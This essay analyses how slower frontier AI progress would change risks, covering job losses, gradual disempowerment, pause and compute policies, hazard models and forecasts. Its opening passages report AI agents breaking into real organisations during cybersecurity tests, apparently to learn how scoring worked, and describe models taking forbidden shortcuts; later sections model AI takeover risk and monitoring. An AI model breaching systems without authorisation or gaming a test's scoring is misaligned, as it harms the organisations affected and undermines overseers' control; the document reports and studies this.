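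AI can also cause harm when nobody intends to misuse it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation suggested that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

AI systems in mid-2026 were therefore capable enough to break into real organisations without authorisation, and stopping frontier training would not remove that ability. The incidents are weaker evidence of how agents behave in everyday use, because hacking tests reward behaviour that most customers never ask for.

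The essay on how AI could go badly describes present failures as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may take a forbidden shortcut to finish its task but does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If this is right, companies can use some AI systems to monitor others without much fear that they will conspire. Bounded failures can still be harmful, because a shortcut taken by an agent that runs a power grid could do far more damage than one taken by an agent that writes software.

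During a plateau, the number of failures would depend on how many agents people used and how often each failed. If Anthropic used ten times as many agents as in August and nothing else changed, its automated monitor would block about 210,000 decisions a month instead of 21,000, and would probably miss more.

The failure rate should fall over time if the models stay the same. Engineers could learn how a model tends to fail and build safeguards around it, without a new model arriving every few months and failing in new ways. But if use grew tenfold, they would have to cut the failure rate to a tenth to keep the total number of failures from rising.

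### Job losses

People lose jobs to AI when employers use it, so the effect of a plateau on employment depends mainly on adoption. Suppose existing models could replace 5 percent of the work at any company that reorganised around them. If a fifth of companies did so, 1 percent of all work would disappear. If adoption then rose to three-fifths, the loss would be 3 percent, even if the models did not improve. This calculation leaves out any new jobs that AI creates.

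Adoption could even speed up. A company that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to wait before it redesigns its work, and a plateau would remove that reason. But companies that had expected AI to keep improving might invest less in it.

The strongest sign of job losses so far is among young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement among workers overall. One explanation is that AI can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than an older colleague's experience. If so, the gap could widen during a plateau as more employers adopt existing tools.

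Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to employment records. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time but had no significant effect on earnings or hours. The surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Higher interest rates and a post-pandemic hiring slump at technology companies could explain part of the gap among young Americans, although the Stanford team tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same companies.

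A slowdown would still help workers whose jobs need capabilities that AI does not have yet. They would have more time to retrain, and students could better predict which skills will stay useful.

### Gradual disempowerment

If people lose their jobs to AI, they could eventually lose political influence too. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

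Competition drives this process. A company that keeps its human workers loses business to one that replaces them, and a government that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. The people who profit can then use their wealth to influence the laws and culture that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could become unable to reverse the change, even without anyone seizing power.

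In its full form, the argument requires further gains in AI capabilities, but not a sudden jump. Institutions stop needing people only when AI can replace most of what people do. In August 2026, Claude was still not fully autonomous even in AI research, one of the areas where AI has advanced fastest.

Taxes show why replacing some workers is so different from replacing nearly all of them. Suppose a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on work. If AI replaces a tenth of that work, the government loses 6 percent of its revenue and still depends heavily on its workers. If AI replaces nine-tenths, the government has to find more than half of its revenue elsewhere, and whoever provides it gains the influence that workers used to have.

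A weaker version of the risk could arise without better models. Agencies can already use AI to screen benefit claims or choose whom to investigate, and after a few years they may no longer employ anyone who could do this work without AI. The essay on how AI could go badly adds that laws against the abuse of power do not yet account for AI's ability to watch people and make decisions about them on a mass scale.

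The risk of gradual disempowerment therefore depends partly on how much society is exposed to AI and partly on whether AI capabilities cross a threshold. If progress plateaued, people would probably keep enough economic importance to resist, but they could still lose control of particular institutions.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think most risks from AI follow its deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing better methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Benefits and harms mostly arrive with adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

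If they are right, a slowdown at the frontier would make little difference for years, since society would still be absorbing older models. Policymakers should then focus on how people use AI and on making society more resilient, as they would for other technologies. Diagnostic systems have taken a long time to move from research results to hospital use, which supports this view.

Critics, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, reply that AI can spread much faster than electricity did. Workers can open a chatbot without waiting for their employer to rebuild anything, and AI can help with its own adoption. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, from the United Nations intellectual property agency (WIPO), finds more generally that newer technologies have spread faster than older ones.

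The critics' more important objection is that some dangers do not require diffusion. A developer can use a new model in its own research before outsiders know about it, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside one company. The attack on Hugging Face is a smaller example of harm from inside a developer, since it came from a test rather than a customer's use of a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a good case about fraud, job losses and most other everyday harms, but a weaker one about risks that arise inside frontier developers. Their account would become more accurate if capabilities plateaued, because harm could then grow mainly through wider or different use of existing models.

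### Dangers that a slowdown could create

If better models failed to arrive, the market fall of November 2026 could turn into lasting losses for shareholders, lenders and suppliers, and for towns that had expanded their power supply for data centres that never opened. Developers short of money might cut safety staff, whose work brings in little revenue. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its models to a buyer with weaker safeguards.

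Developers that survived would have to compete in other ways. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders who lose their technical advantage to protect their position by building AI into products that customers already use and find hard to leave. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes a fictional plateau in which companies turn from training larger models to selling software, and AI companions become more emotionally engaging and addictive. The scenario is not evidence, but it shows how pressure to earn money from existing models could increase the harm they do.

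If progress slowed, testing each model properly would take up a smaller share of its time on the market. Two weeks of tests take up about 8 percent of that time if the model's successor arrives after six months, but only 2 percent if it arrives after two years. Customers would also have longer to discover which products were unreliable.

But acting on a bad result would become more expensive. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 ready within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer whose next model was two years away would have to repair the model it had or go without a new product for all that time, so it would be under much more pressure to decide that the model was safe enough to sell.

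## Does slower progress lower the total risk?

A slowdown shrinks some risks, postpones others and lets a few grow, so its effect on total risk depends largely on how people use the extra time. Slower progress lowers the chance of a catastrophe if safety research advances far enough before each new capability arrives. Otherwise it can raise that chance, because people spend longer with systems that are already dangerous. Recent economic models make these conditions precise, but most of their numbers are judgements.

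### A worked example

Suppose AI has to advance through a range of capabilities before the danger passes. The step hazard, which comes from building each stronger model, totals 0.30 over the whole range, however long that takes. The state hazard, which comes from having such models in use, is 0.01 a month. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Path | Months | Step hazard | State hazard | Total (H) | Probability of catastrophe |
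|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 38 percent |
| Half speed, nothing learned | 36 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 48 percent |
| Half speed, safety research halves all hazard | 36 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 28 percent |

For the delay to help, safety research has to reduce all hazard by more than 27 percent, which would bring 0.66 back below 0.48.

The example assumes that the danger ends once AI has crossed the range. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supports this assumption by arguing that a superintelligence would either cause a catastrophe or be able to prevent all later ones. If the danger continues instead, slowing down looks better. With a state hazard that stays at 0.01 a month after the crossing, the fast path also reaches 0.66 by month 36. The slow path is then no worse over those three years, and anything safety researchers learn is a net gain.

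### Risk from time and risk from progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that concern for long-term survival usually favours faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Dividing by dA/dt, the pace of progress, gives the time spent at each level, so faster progress reduces exposure at every level. Permanent stagnation is the worst case, because even a small constant hazard eventually causes a catastrophe. For example, if the world kept returning to its 1924 state, it would live through the 20th century's nuclear standoffs again and again.

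Trammell and Aschenbrenner state two limits to their argument. Acceleration helps only if technology eventually makes the world safe, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also has to speed up protection along with danger. Suppose the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², because safety measures improve over time regardless of technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. This resembles the worry that AI capabilities might speed up while safety research and legislation do not.

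Some danger comes from progress itself. In slides for the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) model this *transition risk* at any moment as proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power ζ. The total risk over a fixed range of technology is then proportional to the pace raised to ζ − 1. Speed makes no difference to the total for ordinary step hazard, which has a ζ of 1, but slower progress lowers it for a pace-dependent risk, which has a ζ above 1.

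When ζ is above 1, there is a safest speed. With ζ = 2 in the worked example, and with AI moving at v times full speed, the cumulative hazard is

H = 0.30v + 0.18/v

H is lowest at about 77 percent of full speed, where the crossing takes 23 months and the probability of catastrophe is 37 percent. A small slowdown therefore helps a little even if nobody learns anything, but at half speed H is 0.51, slightly higher than at full speed. In general, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add in the December 2025 version that the safest rate "may easily be high".

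The models' optimistic results depend partly on policy. As people get richer, they have more to lose and can better afford safety, so the hazard may rise at first and later fall, provided governments weigh safety sensibly against consumption. The models also cover all technology over an unlimited future, and a two-year delay to one technology is very different from permanent stagnation. They therefore provide a good argument against stopping progress forever, but a much weaker one against slowing frontier AI for a while.

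### Four ways to pace a developer

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, wants governments to slow AI development around the point where AI can fully automate software engineering. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, sets out four options:

1. Temporarily ban improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
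2. Set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company has to publish.
3. Let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap each company's existential risk, for example at 1 percent a month, and have independent assessors estimate it.

The publication rule in the second option helps with enforcement, because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that had to publish its results would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research, since its competitors would benefit too.

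The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if the government can carry it out well, because it slows companies only when slowing reduces risk. But the cap depends on assessors' opinions. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

To illustrate the cap, the proposal supposes that AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that "takeoff period" at 75 percent without the cap and around 40 percent with it. The team says it is "highly uncertain" about these matters and gives the numbers as an example.

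### Gan's model

Gan builds these numbers into a model of one developer. The developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research raises the capability level F, and better models make that research faster. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger of every later model:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

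As before, h is the state hazard and k the step hazard. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. Total compute doubles every six months. Because progress accelerates, the last three months of the takeoff period contain half the capability gains and three-quarters of the danger.

There are no measurements of how much protection a month of safety research provides, so Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's 40 percent. He treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, and gets 40 percent if each month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months multiply later hazard by 0.356, which reduces the full-speed total from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. The 8.3 percent, the model's most important number,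 is therefore derived from the AI Futures Project's guess about the outcome.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. That takes about 17 months if all compute goes to safety, and the developer has 30 months, including the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule could guarantee both.

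One policy comes close to that limit. For 12 months the developer puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth for capability research instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure assumes fully productive safety research, so the gap would be larger if both figures used the minimum.

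Under this policy, customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because both compute and models are much better by the end. But a company that depends on revenue could hardly finance 30 months without it, so the policy would need public money or very patient investors. If the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed productivity, another version of the policy would reduce the loss to 4 percent over five years, though customers would still lose about half of the value in the first two.

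All these results depend on uncertain inputs, which Gan calls "judgments, not estimates". He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, while surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. The model is more useful for showing what has to be true for delay to work, and the 8 percent is not a forecast of what a pause would achieve. For instance, if safety research produces nothing in the model, minimum compute shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a rule that restricts AI research to older models raises it by 17.

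Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when extra time helps most. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and AI can do more of the safety work. In Gan's main scenario, a pause helps most at the start, because what is learned early makes every later model safer and the first models are still fairly safe. From month 16 of that scenario, pausing at the usual level of safety research makes things worse.

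The disagreement depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether early findings still apply to those models. If productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best time for a year-long pause moves to month 9. In that case, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

### Pauses while compute keeps growing

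Companies can keep installing chips during a pause in capability research. In Gan's model, a pause can therefore reduce the total risk even if nobody learns anything during it. A developer that pauses for the first 12 months resumes with four times the compute, which doubles its research speed, so it spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. Waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard and the faster research subtracts 0.20, so the probability of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 13 raises the probability, because the developer has a more dangerous model during the pause.

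This result assumes that ζ is 1, meaning that moving fast through a capability range adds no step hazard. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the faster crossing could add more danger than it removes.

### What a rival changes

The main model represents the rival only as a 12-month limit on delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind. This follower initially makes about 80 percent of its progress by copying the leader, a share Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's estimates. If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader whose rivals depend on copying can therefore halt for longer than its lead in months suggests.

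Some rules that lower risk when there is only one developer raise it when a rival keeps racing. The middle column of the table below shows the range across ten versions of Gan's safety technology. The last column includes catastrophes caused by either country.

| Rule for the leader | Change in catastrophe probability, no rival | Global probability, rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | None | 80 percent |
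| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower | 29 percent |
| Minimum compute shares | 15 to 71 points lower | 41 percent |
| Only older models for AI research | From 36 points lower to 12 higher | 87 percent |
| Cap on monthly hazard | From 74 points lower to 24 higher | 97 percent |

The last two rules do badly because they slow development mainly near the end. The rival then catches up when both countries have very capable models, and its models have fewer safeguards. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's preferred option if the United States adopts it alone, although the figures apply to particular settings of each rule.

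A joint pause avoids this problem, but either country may advance in secret. Because compute keeps growing, a secret programme gets faster the later it starts. If the follower started at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it started after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

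Gan calculates how long both countries would find it worthwhile to pay for inspections that deter cheating, which is 18.9 months in his example. If the countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Deterrence in this model is fairly weak, because a secret advance at the minimum level of inspection would still succeed about two times in three.

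The dates depend on national payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, an agreement works only between months 6 and 10. The assumption about how the danger ends matters even more. A two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish makes both safe, and 79 percent if each country's danger lasts until that country finishes. The finding that reaction time shrinks is firmer because it assumes only that chips keep accumulating. It also suggests that an agreement would last longer if it limited new chips as well as training.

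### The overhang argument

The most common objection to slowing down also assumes that compute would keep growing, so that an overhang would build up and make the eventual rebound more dangerous.

1. Chips, power and research ideas keep accumulating while frontier development is slow.
2. Developers can put them to use quickly once the slowdown ends.
3. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the slowdown.
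4. The faster rise adds more danger than the slowdown removed.

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, supports the first premise by pointing out that computing power gets cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI. If developers had invented today's language models when compute was already 100 times more cost-efficient, he argues, progress would have been much faster, leaving less time to study the risks. But in 2026 AI companies pay for much of the improvement in AI chips, so a slowdown that cut their spending would also slow that improvement. Ideas might build up more reliably than hardware gains, because researchers can test many of them on small machines.

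How quickly developers can use the resources depends on what they were doing in the meantime. They could move chips from serving customers back to research within days, though training a large model would still take months. A government could also lift a limit in stages. The AI Futures Project worries most about a long international agreement, under which unused compute becomes "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses. Its plan for such an agreement therefore includes a mechanism it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

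Dangerous capabilities can still arrive later after a slowdown, even if progress then speeds up. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start then needs about 11 months for the takeoff period instead of 18, so it finishes about five months later than it would have without the pause. The rebound cancels more than half of the delay, and people have less time at each level to notice problems.

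The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. In the worked example, a 12-month pause is followed by an 11-month crossing. If ζ is 1, H is 0.30 + 0.23 = 0.53, and safety research during the pause has to remove only about a tenth of the hazard to make the pause worthwhile. If ζ is 2, the faster crossing raises the step hazard to 0.49 and H to 0.72, so safety research has to remove a third. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, and the pauses of 2026 were too short to reveal it.

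The extra compute can also make a pause safer. For example, the policy of learning first and then repeating the old path works only because the developer has far more chips when it resumes and uses most of them for safety. The overhang argument is therefore a stronger objection to ending a slowdown abruptly than to slowing down.

### Complacency during a plateau

Leicht thinks a plateau would also weaken the institutions that are supposed to use the extra time. With few dramatic advances, politicians would lose interest in regulation, and companies would press them to remove rules to restart growth. People who had warned of rapidly growing dangers would seem to have raised false alarms. Policymakers might then distrust their new proposals as well as their earlier ones, even if the dangers had only been postponed.

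He adds that risks could rise sharply when progress resumed. By then people would be used to AI, and companies would have built it into their products, so a new generation of models could spread almost at once. The weaknesses of early chatbots did little harm because few people depended on them. Similar weaknesses in the first models after a plateau could affect many more people before developers fixed them. If those models worked on different principles, some existing safety methods might not work on them.

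This political argument is untested so far. Leicht wrote in August 2024 that investors might soon lose patience, but AI capabilities and spending kept growing for the next two years. Existing systems could also keep politicians' attention on AI during a plateau by causing accidents, fraud or job losses. Still, his argument points to a weakness in the case for delay. In the worked example, halving the pace of progress helps only if safety research removes more than 27 percent of the hazard, and that is much less likely if governments cut their testing staff because the danger seems to have passed.

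Leicht recommends that people who warn about AI say openly that progress may stall, and that governments invest in expertise and access to companies' systems. Both would remain useful whether progress is fast or slow, but a law written for one predicted capability might not.

### Does the cause of the slowdown matter?

These models mostly assume that a regulator decides to slow development and that compute keeps growing anyway. If public opposition or a shortage of money caused the slowdown instead, different resources would remain available. In the table, E marks effects already observed, at least on a small scale, and R marks effects that rest on reasoning.

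| | Cost | Regulation or a deliberate pause | Public rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | Keeps running, sometimes for another developer (E) | Moves from training to customers or safety research (R) | Keeps running, because most restrictions cover new sites (E) |
| Safety budgets | Probably shrink, because safety brings in little revenue (R) | Developers do security work during a short pause (E); rules could require more (R) | Change little (R) |
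| Rivals abroad | Slow down too if investment falls worldwide (R) | Catch up unless they join in or lack chips (R) | Gain data centres that move abroad (R) |
| Deployment of current models | Companies sell them harder to raise revenue (R) | Continues, and may grow if freed chips serve customers (R) | Continues, as AI use rose despite opposition to data centres (E) |
| Speed of any rebound | Fast after a short bust, slow after a long one (R) | Fast if a long limit ends suddenly (R) | Gradual, because new sites take time to build (R) |

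Evidence is lacking on some points and thin on others. xAI's deal to share computing capacity with Anthropic shows that compute can move between developers, but neither company had failed. OpenAI fixed security flaws during its September pause, but the pause lasted only 11 days. The evidence on public rejection is somewhat better, since hundreds of local restrictions were in force by late 2026, and most stopped new construction without affecting data centres already operating.

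Safety budgets are especially hard to predict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that resource constraints, market structure and institutions all affect how developers divide their effort between speed and safety. A shortage of money could therefore have different effects in different markets. A developer struggling to stay in business might cut safety research first, while one whose competitors had all run out of money might feel less pressure to rush.

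In the worked example, a slowdown caused by cost could easily resemble the second path, on which AI takes twice as long and nobody learns anything, although a long bust would leave less of an overhang. Regulation is the most likely to produce the third path because it can direct freed compute into safety research, but it also leaves the most usable chips behind and depends most on what rivals do. Public rejection at the scale seen in 2026 would barely move AI off the first path, because Rystad Energy expected even repeated pauses in Texas to reduce US data-centre capacity by only about 4 percent at the end of 2029.

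## How can a risk be forecast when the pace is uncertain?

Gan's model gives a probability of catastrophe for each path that AI development could take, but nobody knows which path it will take. A forecaster can estimate the risk on each path, then average the estimates, weighting each by how likely its path is. In 2025 and 2026, governments and research groups published several sets of paths, and other groups forecast when advanced AI would arrive, but hardly any of them estimated both the risk on each path and how likely each path was.

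### Weighting the trajectories

The probability of a harm by a given date is

P(harm by date) = Σ P(trajectory) × P(harm by date, given that trajectory)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the trajectories. The formula works only if the trajectories don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

The table applies this method to two harms by 2030, using invented numbers. One harm requires stronger models than today's, and the other comes from models already in use. The forecaster starts with one set of weights, then sees signs of a slowdown.

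| | Continued progress | Slower progress | Stalled progress | Total with initial weights | Total with revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 50 percent | 35 percent | 15 percent | | |
| Revised weights | 25 percent | 45 percent | 30 percent | | |
| Harm that needs stronger models | 10 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent | 6.6 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Harm from existing models | 20 percent | 22 percent | 22 percent | 21.0 percent | 21.5 percent |

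For the harm that needs stronger models, the initial total is 0.50 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 1, or about 6.6 percent. The signs of a slowdown lower this total by nearly a third, but they hardly change the total for the harm from existing models, because its risk is about the same on every trajectory. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore matters only for harms whose probability differs a lot between trajectories.

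### What a single number leaves out

A forecaster who reports only the total hides this difference. Suppose two people both put the risk at 6.6 percent, but one uses the figures in the table and the other believes the risk is the same at any pace. After signs of a slowdown, the first would lower the estimate to 4.6 percent and the second would not change it. Readers who saw only the totals could not work out how to update either estimate.

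Leaving the date out of a forecast causes a different mistake. Suppose the harm that needs stronger models has a 12 percent probability by 2045 with continued progress, 11 percent with slower progress and 6 percent if progress stalls. The same change in weights lowers the total only from 10.8 to 9.8 percent. That is a 9 percent reduction in the risk by 2045, compared with about 30 percent for the risk by 2030, because slower progress mostly delays the harm.

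The cause of a slowdown can also affect the harm. The 4 percent for slower progress might be an average of 5 percent if money runs short and 2 percent if regulators move compute into safety research, with a shortage of money twice as likely. That average is wrong once the cause is known, so the forecaster should split "slower progress" into two trajectories.

A serious AI accident might itself lead governments to slow development, so many futures with a slowdown would also contain an accident. The probability of an accident given a slowdown could then be high even if slowing down makes accidents less likely. A conditional forecast gives the risk in futures where a slowdown happens, which can differ from the risk that would result from choosing to slow down.

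### Four sets of trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD's four scenarios by the work AI could do in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can do many tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of help. If it slows, they can do well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that take a month, and if it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work in general.

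The OECD team reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated past trends. It assigned no probabilities, and the experts it consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace. Its evidence ends in October 2025, so in the "stalled" scenario capabilities plateau at roughly that month's level. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen well above that level, so using the scenario in late 2026 requires moving the plateau up to the current level.

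The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, groups five scenarios into three trajectories in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Two of the scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", share the slow trajectory. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", capable open models are widely available, many more organisations use AI, and many harms are hard to contain with security measures. A single estimate of the risk under slower progress would therefore average two very different scenarios.

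The British scenarios began in 2023 with workshops involving more than 70 experts. The office identified five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It eliminated the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds new evidence and a sixth uncertainty, job displacement. It gives no likelihoods and assumes no new action by the UK government. The five scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so they do not fit the formula, although the three trajectories might.

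The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team used its own judgement and expert feedback to discard combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then wrote five scenarios with two endings each. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, although it considered them plausible, because futures with misuse matter more for policy. The likelihood of a bad ending therefore can't be inferred from the number of bad endings.

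One of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios is a plateau, with two endings that depend on a final, very large training run. In the benign ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people have time to adapt to the systems they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, and an open-weight developer matches the result four months later. A research group then breaks through that model's safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions in a wave of ransomware attacks. We can learn little from this ending about the dangers of a plateau, because the crime wave follows a jump in capabilities.

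Only *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from Germany's appliedAI Institute, gives probabilities. As of 6 August 2026, it gave a 5 percent chance that progress would plateau over the next 36 months, a 50 percent chance that it would continue at the recent pace, and a 45 percent chance that it would accelerate. The institute uses AI to track signals such as test scores and the sale of humanoid robots, and its experts review the results.

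In its 5 percent estimate, the institute takes little account of the causes of a slowdown that people were discussing in late 2026. It leaves out regulation, which it regards as affecting deployment but not the speed of progress. It tracks investment in data centres, but it made its assessment three months before the market fall of November. It also has no category for progress at, say, half the recent pace, even though it presents the three projections as covering every possibility. For these reasons, a forecaster cannot simply put the institute's percentages into the formula.

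| Publisher | Evidence up to | How the trajectories were chosen | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | October 2025 | Research review, interviews and past trends | None |
| UK Government Office for Science | 2026 | Combinations of major uncertainties, narrowed down by experts | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | April 2025 | Combinations of nine yes-or-no answers, narrowed down by judgement | None |
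| appliedAI Institute | August 2026 | Three speeds of progress, weighted by tracking four technical drivers | 5, 50 and 45 percent |

The appliedAI Institute describes the consequences of each projection of AI progress in words. For example, it expects more convincing phishing during a plateau and routine use of autonomous cyber weapons if progress accelerates, but it doesn't estimate how much damage either would do.

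### Forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes closest to the full calculation. The institute asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and how each would affect the US economy. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance and moderate or rapid progress a combined 61 percent. AI experts gave the two faster scenarios 62 percent, and superforecasters gave them 55 percent.

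| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 59.2 percent | 57.0 percent | 55.0 percent |

The growth figures come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* and the employment figures from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. In 2025, 62.6 percent of adults were working or looking for work.

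The pace of AI progress matters less for that share than what employers do with AI. If economists raised the probability of slow progress from 39 to 60 percent, their weighted forecast for the share would rise by less than one percentage point. This calculation treats the medians as averages. Their uncertainty within the rapid scenario is much larger, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 45.5 to 61 percent.

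The wording of such questions can change what the answers mean. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later judge progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid. This is different from asking how likely each outcome is. A forecaster who is certain that 60 percent of the panel will choose "slow" should give "slow" a 100 percent chance of winning the vote, not 60. The institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers.

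Forecasts can also depend on a measurement instead of a scenario. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if models achieved certain test results. People can later check whether a model achieved such a result, but they may never agree on whether progress was "moderate".

No comparable set of forecasts gives the probability of loss of control or a major cyberattack at each pace of progress. To fill that gap, a survey would need a separate question about each harm at each pace, with a date and a stated cause for any slowdown.

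### When forecasters expect advanced AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, but forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. An AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

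In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives an overall probability of about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

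Forecasts depend on how the milestone is defined. On 26 July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Other definitions can widen this four-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' estimate for the full automation of labour became 48 years earlier between surveys, but was still 2116. That milestone requires companies to deploy AI everywhere, as well as AI that is able to replace people.

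The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

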